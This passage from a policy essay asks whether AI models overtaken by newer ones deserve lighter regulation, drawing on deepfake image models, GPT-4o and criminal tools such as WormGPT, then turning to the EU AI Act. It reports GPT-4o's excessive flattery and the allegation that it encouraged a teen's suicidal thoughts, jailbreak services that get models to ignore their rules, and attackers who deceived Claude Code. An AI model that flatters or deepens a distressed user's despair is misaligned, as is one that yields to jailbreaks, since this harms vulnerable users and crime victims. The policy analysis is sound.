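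Most of these variants are small add-on files that teach an existing image model one person's appearance. According to Hawkins and colleagues, making one takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. Not all the subjects are famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 deepfake variants the researchers checked more closely, 96 per cent depicted women. Many of the descriptions suggested sexual use, but the researchers couldn't confirm what each variant produced because, for ethical reasons, they generated no images.

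Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face at the time of the study, over two years after its release, though some of those were probably automated. It is a fairly clear example of an old model that people kept using for harmful purposes while much better image generators were available.

But people who make deepfakes do adopt newer models. The German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image generator, in August 2024, and the number of new deepfake variants on Civitai jumped that month. Hawkins and colleagues compared variants of the two model families a few months later.

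| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined on both sites | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants made to depict a real person | 810 (7.3%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Downloads of those variants on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Within about half a year, deepfake variants of Flux had nearly as many downloads as Stable Diffusion variants had accumulated since 2022. The Stable Diffusion total includes variants of later versions, so it overstates the downloads for version 1.5 alone.

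The evidence about child abuse imagery is different because researchers can't legally collect it in the same way. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the huge collection of web images from which the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 took their training data. He recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that had no added safety measures. His recommendation had little effect, as the download figures from 2025 show. Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to make such images, and removed another five to ten models a month. Those numbers cover every kind of image model.

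None of this required a model near the frontier of general capability. It required only convincing pictures, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 could already produce in 2022, although it can't plan a cyberattack or explain a virus. Strict duties for frontier models wouldn't have applied to it even when it was new, so relaxing them for overtaken models makes no difference to the people harmed by its images.

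Laws aimed at the images and at the sites that distribute the tools can help victims of sexual deepfakes. Britain's Online Safety Act already prohibited sharing sexual deepfakes when Hawkins and colleagues wrote, and the government had said it would make creating them a crime. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content. Platforms also seem to enforce their own rules effectively when they try. Civitai bans photorealistic depictions of children, and the researchers found no model variant on the site that was made to produce them. Its rules on depicting adults were much looser, and a variant could stay up as long as the pictures advertising it weren't sexual.

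### GPT-4o and its users' attachment

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's o1 was well ahead of it on Epoch AI's index by the end of that year, but GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025.

OpenAI has confirmed some of the complaints about GPT-4o's behavior. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, users protested so strongly that it brought the model back for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some users had become attached to the model and describes its style as people-pleasing.

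The claims of serious harm come from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and drew him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, blaming GPT-4o for suicides and delusions. It is established that GPT-4o could be excessively agreeable and that some people became attached to it, but the claim that this caused deaths is an allegation.

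The date of Raine's death also limits what his case shows about older models. GPT-4o was behind the frontier by then, but most ChatGPT users still used it, so if the allegations are true, the harm came from a company's main product. The case is still a problem for the view that a model matters less once it is overtaken, because a provider can keep an overtaken model as its default when the better one is slower or costs more to run.

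Use of GPT-4o eventually fell. OpenAI (2026) gave this as one reason for retiring the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

Those subscribers could already use GPT-5 and its successors, which were more capable on almost any benchmark, but they wanted the old model's warmth. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes some of them making their own replacements before the retirement. Developers could still use the real GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT, because it stayed in the API (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

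So the argument from better alternatives doesn't work well here, because it depends on people wanting what a benchmark measures. A criminal looking for the best hacking tool might want that, but a lonely person who trusts a particular model may not want to switch to a more capable one they don't know.

Capability tests would probably not have caught the problem either. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon doesn't show how it responds to a distressed teenager in the third month of a conversation. Of the duties on frontier models, incident reporting is the most likely to help, if the law counts harm to individual users as an incident. The Raine lawsuit was filed 15 months after GPT-4o's release, so a rule that ended incident reporting after a year would have ended it too soon.

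### Criminal text tools

Fraudsters seem likely to use old open-weight models. They need plausible emails more than brilliant reasoning, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The best-known example is WormGPT, which criminals could buy from June 2023. Its maker built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 that was far less capable than GPT-4. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) gives its price as €60 to €100 a month, or €5,000 for a private installation.

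WormGPT soon had imitators. In a study presented at USENIX Security, Lin (2024) identified 14 criminal services of this kind on nine underground marketplaces and forums. Several sellers claimed to run an uncensored model, while others claimed only to have a jailbreak, a prompt that gets an ordinary model to ignore its rules.

*AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of that study, says the tools generally weren't very effective at producing malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites. One service still took in more than $28,000 in two months, which shows that people would pay for such a tool, but not that it helped them commit crimes. The summary adds that a high success rate may not matter much when a criminal can automate thousands of attempts.

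Security companies that looked at the same market were also unimpressed. In 2024 Trend Micro wrote that WormGPT was the only offering it had found that looked like a real language model trained on malicious data. The rest looked like scams or unfinished products. Sophos searched four criminal forums and found several tools whose sellers claimed they could match WormGPT, but sellers' claims are weak evidence in a market with so many scams.

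Later evidence suggests that sellers don't stick with old models. Trend Micro noticed a shift from criminal models to services that sold jailbreaks for mainstream ones. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* describes two newer products sold under the WormGPT name. One, advertised in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model that Mistral had released the previous December. The other, from February 2025, ran on xAI's hosted model, Grok. Neither used GPT-J, although it was still free to download.

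The two choices carry different risks for the seller. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* explains that xAI could look for the criminals' hidden instructions in its traffic and cut off their access, though they might come back with new instructions. Nobody can do this to someone who runs Mixtral on their own machine. Trend Micro also says criminals generally avoid services such as ChatGPT directly, for fear of being traced. This gives more cautious criminals a reason to accept a weaker model, but a fairly recent open-weight model is as private as GPT-J and works better.

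### What more serious attackers choose

Skilled attackers have more to gain from using the best model available. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its hosted programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers had to deceive the model about what they were doing, and Anthropic could see their activity and close their accounts. They could have avoided both problems by downloading an open-weight model, but they presumably thought the better model was worth the trouble.

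Cases like this support relaxing the rules for older models. If the attackers who could do the most damage use the newest hosted models, a regulator with few inspectors should inspect those models first. An older model with working safeguards is a poor choice for such attackers, because it is less capable and its provider can still catch them.

The evidence is skewed towards hosted models, however, because Anthropic can see what people do with Claude on its own servers, but nobody can monitor downloaded models on private computers in the same way. Reports from hosted providers would therefore make hosted models look like attackers' favourite even if they were not. Investigators may also fail to recognise the use of AI in an attack when there is no provider to report it. Attackers' choices in 2025 also depended on the safeguards in place then, and some attackers might well return to an older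 hosted model if its provider stopped guarding it.

### Harms that frontier rules weren't written for

These cases have limited relevance to frontier regulation. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, is about mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. A sexual deepfake can ruin someone's life without coming near that threshold. A fraudulent email or a chatbot that deepens one person's despair also falls far below it, though the total harm may be very large when millions of people use the tools.

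General laws still apply to much of this harm. The families suing OpenAI, for example, rely on ordinary rules about defective products and negligence. If those laws have gaps, a legislature can fill them for both old and new models. Requiring OpenAI to keep testing GPT-4o for biological weapons risks would not have helped Raine.

Critics of relaxing regulation could fairly reply that nobody should wait for a catastrophe as evidence of the danger. But whether a catastrophe is possible depends on what a particular model could do without its filters, which people can test. The popularity of Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't show whether a 2024 chatbot could help someone grow a pathogen.

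The cases show that a regulator can't treat low benchmark scores, or even falling use, as proof that a model can no longer do significant harm. People learned about GPT-4o's effect on its users from complaints, lawsuits and OpenAI's own admissions, some of which came more than a year after the model's release. Its position on an index would not have revealed that effect. A regulator that stops collecting incident reports on overtaken models would have to learn about such problems from the same kinds of complaints, lawsuits and admissions.

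## Regulators' workload, compliance costs and the side effects of exemption

Collecting incident reports about overtaken models takes time that officials could spend on new models. The case for relaxing regulation assumes that officials have little time to spare and that strict duties are expensive for developers. Researchers have good forecasts of how many models the thresholds will cover, but know much less about what supervising each one costs.

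### How many models the thresholds cover

Kumar and Manning project in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that about 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. They started from Epoch AI's records of notable models, modelled several scenarios for how much compute developers would use, and counted the models above each threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) takes a similar approach. Its median scenario continues past trends, a second assumes disappointing progress, and a third assumes a boom.

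| Threshold (FLOP) | Forecast | Period | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Kumar and Manning | By the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | Kumar and Manning | By the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| 10^26 | Epoch AI | By the start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| 10^26 | Epoch AI | By 2030 | 235 (61 to 528) |
| One-tenth of the largest training run so far | Kumar and Manning | Each year, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 new ones |

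Kumar and Manning's ranges for the fixed thresholds are 90 per cent intervals, and Epoch AI's come from its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios.

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows faster each year because smaller models grow along with the largest ones. In any year, a few developers train models near the largest size and many more train smaller ones. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, so a threshold equal to the largest run in one year is about a twentieth of the largest run two years later. By then it also covers the more numerous smaller models. Epoch AI expects 10^26 operations, which was the frontier in 2025, to be average for a notable model in 2030.

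A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run rises as that run grows, so it covers a similar number of new models each year. The number depends on how many developers can keep up with the largest runs. Epoch AI assumes 11 such models in 2030 in its median scenario and 56 in its optimistic one.

Moving the threshold slows the growth of the regulator's total workload, but the workload stops growing only if older models also leave regulation. If a moving threshold applied only to new models, the regulator would gain about 15 models a year and have about 60 after four years. If models also left the regulated category on falling below a tenth of the largest training run, each would stay for at most 18 months at the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, and the regulator would never have more than about 23 at once.

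A threshold that rises with the frontier would sharply reduce the number of regulated models. Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and 22 more that it can't rule out. Its list stops in mid-2025, so the number is certainly higher now. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A threshold at a tenth of that would clearly cover only four of the 25 listed models that have a compute estimate, and two more are at about the threshold.

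These forecasts overstate the work in one way, because they count releases without subtracting models that providers have switched off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still on Epoch AI's list, although Anthropic shut it down in October 2025. The forecasts understate the work in another way, because Epoch AI doesn't count later versions of a model separately if they start from the same main training run.

The number of companies also grows more slowly than the number of models. Only 12 developers trained the 33 models on the list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of them. An official who already knows how OpenAI tests its models has less to learn about the next one.

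### What supervision costs

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. According to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, the work will probably take more than 150 people, but EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for them. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. A larger budget would therefore not fix the staff shortage quickly.

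If the unit stayed at 36 people and had to supervise all 165 models in the 2028 projection, each official would oversee four or five. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, which would be about one official for each of those models.

The workload from four or five models per official would depend on what the official has to do. If every model's developer filed a quarterly report, each official would receive about 18 reports a year, which isn't many. Investigating four or five models in depth would take much longer. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, lasted eight weeks, and its results came out six months later. Relaxing the rules for older models therefore saves a regulator a lot of time if it would otherwise commission new tests of them, but very little if it would only file their reports.

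The Commission's first formal requests for information, in late August 2026, suggest that much of the early work concerns companies rather than individual models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked companies, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Exempting overtaken models would save little of this work if the same companies also sell newer ones.

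Cost figures for developers are even scarcer. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the costs for an average high-risk system, meaning a product for a sensitive use such as recruitment, worth about €170,000. Compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The estimate doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later. There seems to be no official estimate of what it costs a developer to keep one systemic-risk model compliant for a year, or what it costs a regulator to supervise it.

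Without such a figure, it's hard to say how much of a burden the duties are. A million euros a year would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on AI, but it could be prohibitive for a start-up whose model crosses the same threshold a few years later, when computing is cheaper.

### Over-inclusion as a compliance tax

Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, Michelle Lopes Maldonado calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" because developers have to write risk frameworks, pay for audits and file reports even if their models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. She also argues that if a law written for a handful of unusual models covers a couple of hundred, the distinction between frontier models and other capable ones starts to lose its meaning.

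The dilution argument is more convincing than the tax argument because the EU's unit is small, and each week an official spends on a harmless model leaves less time for dangerous ones. The tax argument depends on a figure that nobody has. Some of the laws Maldonado discusses also apply their strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so small companies avoid most of the tax.

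Her argument also supports raising the threshold for new models more than it supports relaxing the rules for older ones. Developers have yet to train most of the couple of hundred models, and many of those will never be near the frontier. Former leaders like GPT-4 will be a small part of the total.

Maldonado wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. She expects this to keep the category small, but it might not. If 200 models could help someone make a biological weapon, a definition based on that capability would include all 200. A regulator could keep the number down only by leaving out models it knew were dangerous.

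### Keeping the cheap duties

One reply to Maldonado is that a few duties probably account for most of the cost, so a regulator can relax those and keep the rest. No published breakdown confirms this, but we can roughly estimate what exempting a single older model would save.

| What the cost mainly depends on | Examples | Saving from exempting one older model |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Security staff, risk framework, a team that handles incident reports | Small, if the company has newer models that need the same things |
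| The model | Repeat evaluations, updated documentation | The whole cost for that model |
| The amount of use | Misuse filters, monitoring | Large for a popular model, small for one that few people use |

Reporting incidents involving older models costs a developer little. OpenAI already needs people to receive and investigate complaints about its newest model, and they can handle complaints about older ones too. In a year without serious incidents, the company has nothing to report. Keeping stored test results costs almost nothing, but a new round of expert testing costs about as much for an older model as for a new one.

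A full exemption would save a company more if its only regulated model is an old one. The company has no newer regulated models over which to spread its fixed costs, so the exemption would also save it the cost of security staff and a reporting team. Such companies have often stopped competing at the frontier, and they may be the least able to pay for compliance. But they're also more likely to neglect an old model if nobody is checking, so the loss of oversight may be greatest where full exemption saves the most money.

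### Regulating the company instead of the model

Another reply is that rules can apply to companies rather than models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes this. Its illustrative wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company's duties would extend to everything it does, including how it guards its research secrets and vets its staff. Ball's earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also suggested regulating firms, partly because a threshold for models would eventually cover smaller firms that couldn't comply.

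Ball and Ramakrishnan object to thresholds for models mainly because they consider training compute a poor proxy that is getting worse. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. People also disagree about what to count, such as failed training runs or the compute used to generate training data. A regulator can check a company's spending more easily than training compute, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models.

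Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in the models it is "training, storing, or deploying". The advantage for older models is that the law would not have to say when a model stops being new. If someone found a way to make GPT-4o much better at hacking, OpenAI would report it in the same document as its findings about newer models, whether or not GPT-4o still counted as a frontier model.

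Exempting older models could also leave risks from using several models together unexamined. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with two models. One is a highly capable agent trained without dangerous biological data, and the other is much weaker but was trained on some. Neither is very dangerous alone, but together they might be. If a regulator had exempted the weaker model because it was old, perhaps nobody would have thought to test the combination.

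A company could try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this with existing methods, such as banking law's tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. They seem to be right, but the approach has other weaknesses that matter more for older models.

If a model's weights are public, regulating the company instead of the model doesn't give the company any more control over other people's copies. Ball says it is unclear how to resolve this problem.

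A company can also stop being covered while people are still using its models. Inflection AI trained two of the models on Epoch AI's list, and Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. A developer in that position could easily end up spending less than $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention an alternative trigger that would partly solve this. The law would cover any developer that has ever trained a model with 10^26 operations, even if its spending later fell. But if the developer closed down, nobody would be left to file the reports. The legislature would have to transfer the duties to whoever bought the weights, and if the weights were public there might be no buyer.

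Finally, a dangerous older model may come from a company that never spent enough to be covered by company-based rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if many models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, these rules would still be necessary but might not be adequate. They admit that they have no very good answer for the remaining risks and recommend investing heavily in resilience.

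Company-based rules work well for hosted models that have been overtaken but belong to companies still at the frontier. These are probably most of the older models that matter to a regulator, but they're also the easiest to supervise under any system.

### Whether exemption keeps old models in use

Exempting older models could also encourage people to keep using them. Economists and lawyers have studied this effect in pollution rules that were stricter for new equipment than for old.

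In *Differentiated Regulation* (1982), the economist Howard Gruenspecht studied emissions standards that applied only to new cars. Such standards make new cars more expensive, so some owners keep their older, more polluting cars longer. He simulated how American drivers would respond to tighter standards and found that total emissions of some pollutants could rise for several years, until enough people had replaced their old cars.

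*Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007), by Jonathan Remy Nash and Richard Revesz, analyses the history and economics of the US Clean Air Act, which imposed strict standards on new power plants and factories but spared existing ones until their owners modified them. The exemption made the old plants more valuable, and many owners kept them running for decades, although lawmakers had expected them to close in due course.

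In *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue found that stricter rules for new plants led American electric utilities to keep older equipment between 1969 and 1983, but they found no clear increase in emissions.

Exemption could similarly give providers of hosted models a reason to keep old models available, and possibly to steer customers towards them. If a provider has to pay for filters, monitoring and repeat tests on a new model but not on an old one, the old one becomes cheaper to offer. Some customers might also prefer the old model because it refuses fewer requests.

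But a car still works after 15 years and a power plant after 40, while most of the hosted models discussed above lasted less than 18 months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a year-old model would have to become almost 90 per cent cheaper to compete on price with a new one of the same ability, and exemption from safety duties is very unlikely to save that much.

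Price matters less to customers who want one particular model, such as a scientist who has validated a method with it or a person attached to GPT-4o. For these models the provider's fixed costs matter more. Suppose the remaining duties on an old model cost $500,000 a year. That is a negligible one cent per task if the model performs 50 million tasks a year, but $5 per task if it performs 100,000, in which case the provider would probably shut it down. Exemption is therefore most likely to keep models with few but loyal users available. That could be good for science, but some loyal users may be vulnerable, as some of GPT-4o's were.

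The EU already provides a small test of this kind. Models released before 2 August 2025 have a transitional period before the rules apply to them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Of the four models whose shutdown dates appear above, the two released before that date stayed available for longer on average. This is no evidence of a strong effect, since GPT-4o, which had unusually devoted users, accounts for almost the whole difference. But four models are also far too few to rule out a strong effect.

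Lifting the duties of an open-weight model's developer does not affect how long people keep their copies. The exemption could still affect a company that offers the model as a hosted service, if the law already applied to that company.

### New products built on exempt models

The exemption for power plants also led to decades of dispute. It lasted only until an owner modified a plant, so owners and regulators argued over which work was a modification and which was routine maintenance. Owners had good reason to rebuild an old plant piece by piece and call it repair.

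An AI developer could do much the same by training an exempt model further, giving it new tools, and selling the result under a new name while claiming the old exemption. The change in ability can be large. DeepSeek made R1, its well-known reasoning model, by further training an existing model, V3, and Epoch AI counts the two as one model.

Even without an exemption for older models, regulators already have to decide when a model built from another counts as separate. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, discusses OpenAI's Luna and Sol models. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna, it might in theory not have to publish a separate summary of Sol's training data unless the two differ significantly. AIAL plans to treat such models as separate in its future assessments.

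An exemption would make it matter much more whether a changed model counts as an update or a new model, because calling it an update could free it from duties that apply to new models. Treating every change as a new model would be unworkable when developers adjust their weights almost every week. If regulators counted only changes in the amount of training, they would miss gains from better software. It would make more sense to exempt a particular version with a stated set of tools, and to end the exemption when the developer adds something that could make a dangerous task easier.

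Other companies could still build on an exempt model. Most of their products would be harmless, and a small firm that turns an old model into a tool for summarising contracts shouldn't have to repeat the tests for biological weapons. But if a firm trained the same model on virology data and gave it laboratory software, the regulator could learn very little about the new product from the original developer's tests.

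## What current laws do when a model falls behind

American lawmakers chose to regulate old power plants less strictly, but few legislators have made a similar choice about old AI models. Whether legal duties still apply to a model after it falls behind mostly depends on definitions and deadlines written with new models in mind.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, have both been behind the frontier since August 2025 at the latest, when GPT-5 took first place on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and about 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. This puts GPT-4 above the European compute threshold but below the American ones, and Grok-3 above them all.

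### A moving definition and a fixed number

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for systemic-risk models, which it defines by comparison with other models. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's definitions, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A systemic risk must be specific to such capabilities.

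Read literally, this wording targets whichever models are most advanced at the time, even though lawmakers were partly worried about fixed capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Once many models can give that help, the danger is no longer specific to the most advanced ones.

The compute threshold, by contrast, doesn't depend on how a model compares with newer ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so GPT-4 meets that test however far behind it falls.

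The European Commission expects the level of high-impact capabilities to change over time, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, adds that the models in this class may change as society adapts to more advanced AI. That is close to the argument for relaxing regulation, but the guidelines don't give an overtaken model a way out of the class.

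A model's training compute can, however, increase. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life, including further training after release. It also tells providers below the threshold to keep tracking their compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Epoch AI puts about three per cent below the threshold, could therefore become a systemic-risk model through a little extra training, even while its rivals pull further ahead. (Providers' own estimates may be off by up to 30 per cent, so DeepSeek might already have to treat it as one.)

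If a model left the Act's systemic-risk class, its provider would still need technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. But a model outside that class can be exempt from most of the documentation duties if it is released under a free and open-source licence. Leaving the class could therefore remove more duties for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

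### Contesting the presumption

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model meets the threshold can still argue that the model does not belong in the class. The provider may present these arguments with its notification, which is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

That may be before training ends, because developers plan their computing in advance. The Commission therefore accepts forecasts of a model's benchmark scores as well as actual results. It also advises providers to describe the model's size, training data, expected tools and anything else that affects what it can do.

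The provider has to produce enough evidence to call the presumption clearly into question. The European Commission then assesses whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, taking into account how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards don't remove a model from the systemic-risk class. If a model could help make a weapon but its provider has a good filter, the Commission still considers it a systemic-risk model and treats the filter as part of the provider's compliance.

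If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the strict duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so contesting does not delay them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also reimpose the duties by designating the model individually.

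This would be a reasonable procedure for relaxing the duties on an older model, since the provider has to supply evidence and the Commission can change its mind. But a company with a new leading model can't honestly claim, when it notifies the Commission, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Two years later the claim would be true, but the Act doesn't provide for a second round of arguments.

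A provider might still argue that its model has left the class automatically because it no longer has high-impact capabilities. The definition partly supports this. So does the Act's requirement that the Commission keep an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, which would make little sense if models could never leave it. But the presumption based on training compute would remain, and a provider that dropped its safeguards because of its own reading of the Act would risk a fine. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

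### Models that the Commission designates

The Act provides for later reassessment of one group of models, those that the European Commission has individually designated as posing systemic risk. Under *Article 52*, their providers can request reassessment six months after designation, and again six months after each refusal. Each request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation decision.

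A good reason to lift a model's designation might be a new test showing that its instructions for making a pathogen don't work. It's less clear that the release of a better model would be enough, because the Commission can designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities. Its criteria include access to tools and the number of users, and a chatbot could keep its 100 million users after a rival passes it on a benchmark.

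So the Act gives a clearer way out of the stricter rules to a model that officials have studied and found worrying than to one that merely used a lot of compute in training. This seems accidental. The lawmakers probably saw compute as a temporary stand-in for capability and expected the Commission to keep updating the threshold.

Designation can also bring an older model back under strict duties. If a model had left the class and people then found a way to make it much better at hacking, the Commission could designate it, even if it was far below the threshold at which a new model attracts attention. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to require risk-reduction measures, or ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials will generally try technical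 discussions with the provider first.

### The deadline for models already on sale

GPT-4 and Grok-3 came out before the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Article 111(3) of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring such models into compliance.

This reverses the usual argument for relaxing regulation. These duties did not apply to GPT-4 when it was the best model in the world and nobody understood it well. If OpenAI still offers it in the EU in August 2027, they will start to apply then, more than four years after its release.

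Many models will be withdrawn before the deadline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for example, have earlier API shutdown dates, so they will never have to comply unless another platform keeps them on the market. The transition period was meant to give companies time to prepare, but it completely exempts models like these.

The Commission also makes allowances for old training runs. Providers don't have to retrain old models, or make them unlearn material, if they can't undo what they did, or if information about the training data is missing or would take disproportionate effort to recover. They have to disclose and justify such gaps. These allowances mostly concern copyright and training data, so they don't excuse a provider from testing whether an old model can help with a cyberattack.

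A provider might be able to keep the later deadline for an older base model while the model's abilities approach the frontier. The Commission counts later development of the same base model as part of one model's life, so a version that xAI built from Grok-3 in 2026 could arguably wait until August 2027 too, even if it was much more capable. American regulators had the same problem with power plants that their owners rebuilt piece by piece.

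Under the Commission's rule of thumb, another company that modifies Grok-3 becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That would be about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, roughly seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A company could greatly change what Grok-3 can do with far less compute.

The late deadline may also give OpenAI an unusual chance to get GPT-4 exempted. If OpenAI has not yet notified the Commission of the model, it could presumably do so in 2027 and include its arguments then. Since the Commission looks at the most advanced models at the time of notification, OpenAI could point out that GPT-4 is dozens of index points behind and used only about twice the threshold amount of compute. xAI could try the same for Grok-3, but would have to rely more heavily on test results because the model's training took about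 46 times the threshold. The provider of a leading model released after August 2025 does not have this opportunity, because it has to notify the Commission while the model is new.

### Where the threshold review stands

The Commission could take older models out of the systemic-risk category by raising the threshold. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this with a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

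In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported changing the threshold and adding a way to rebut the classification. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months, and the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

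The threshold for the presumption was still 10^25 operations on 27 July 2026, less than a week before enforcement began. The European Commission's text from that date incorporates the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the threshold.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would end the presumption for GPT-4 but not for Grok-3. To end it for Grok-3, the Commission would have to raise the threshold above 4.6 × 10^26, which is close to the largest training run on Epoch AI's list. That would also end the presumption for nearly every other model on the list, including much better ones that used less compute. Changing the threshold is therefore close to useless for a model like Grok-3, which took an enormous amount of compute but soon fell behind.

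### What the Code of Practice relaxes

The EU's most deliberate relaxation is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), which sets out how providers of systemic-risk models can demonstrate compliance. Most of these providers have signed it, and the rest must show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code identifies how the model could cause large-scale harm, tests it, decides whether the risks are acceptable and sends the results to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report. After release, the signatory must keep watching for new risks. Three parts of the Code can reduce this work for an older model.

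#### Fewer scheduled reports

A signatory must update the Model Report at least every six months while the model is among the most capable it has on the market. These scheduled updates stop once the signatory releases better models. The signatory can also skip an update if the model hasn't changed, or if it will release a more capable one in less than a month.

This rule compares a model only with others from the same company. OpenAI can stop the scheduled updates for a model that is still better than most of its rivals' products, as long as OpenAI offers better models. A company whose best model is two years behind everyone else's has to continue the updates for that model. This is an odd result if the aim is to monitor the frontier, but the rule is easy to apply because each company knows which of its own models are best.

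An overtaken model still needs a new report if there is good reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give several examples that fit older models well. The provider may have trained the model further or given it new tools. A similar model may have been involved in a serious incident, or researchers may have found much better ways to test for dangerous capabilities. If the provider changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

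This partly answers the objection that old models can gain new abilities. If someone discovers software that makes existing models far better at hacking, the provider shouldn't wait for a scheduled report. But the provider has to notice the discovery, and its engineers may be paying more attention to the next release than to one from 2023.

#### An exemption from security

The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The reasoning is that theft of such a model would add little risk, because the thieves could already download a more capable one for free.

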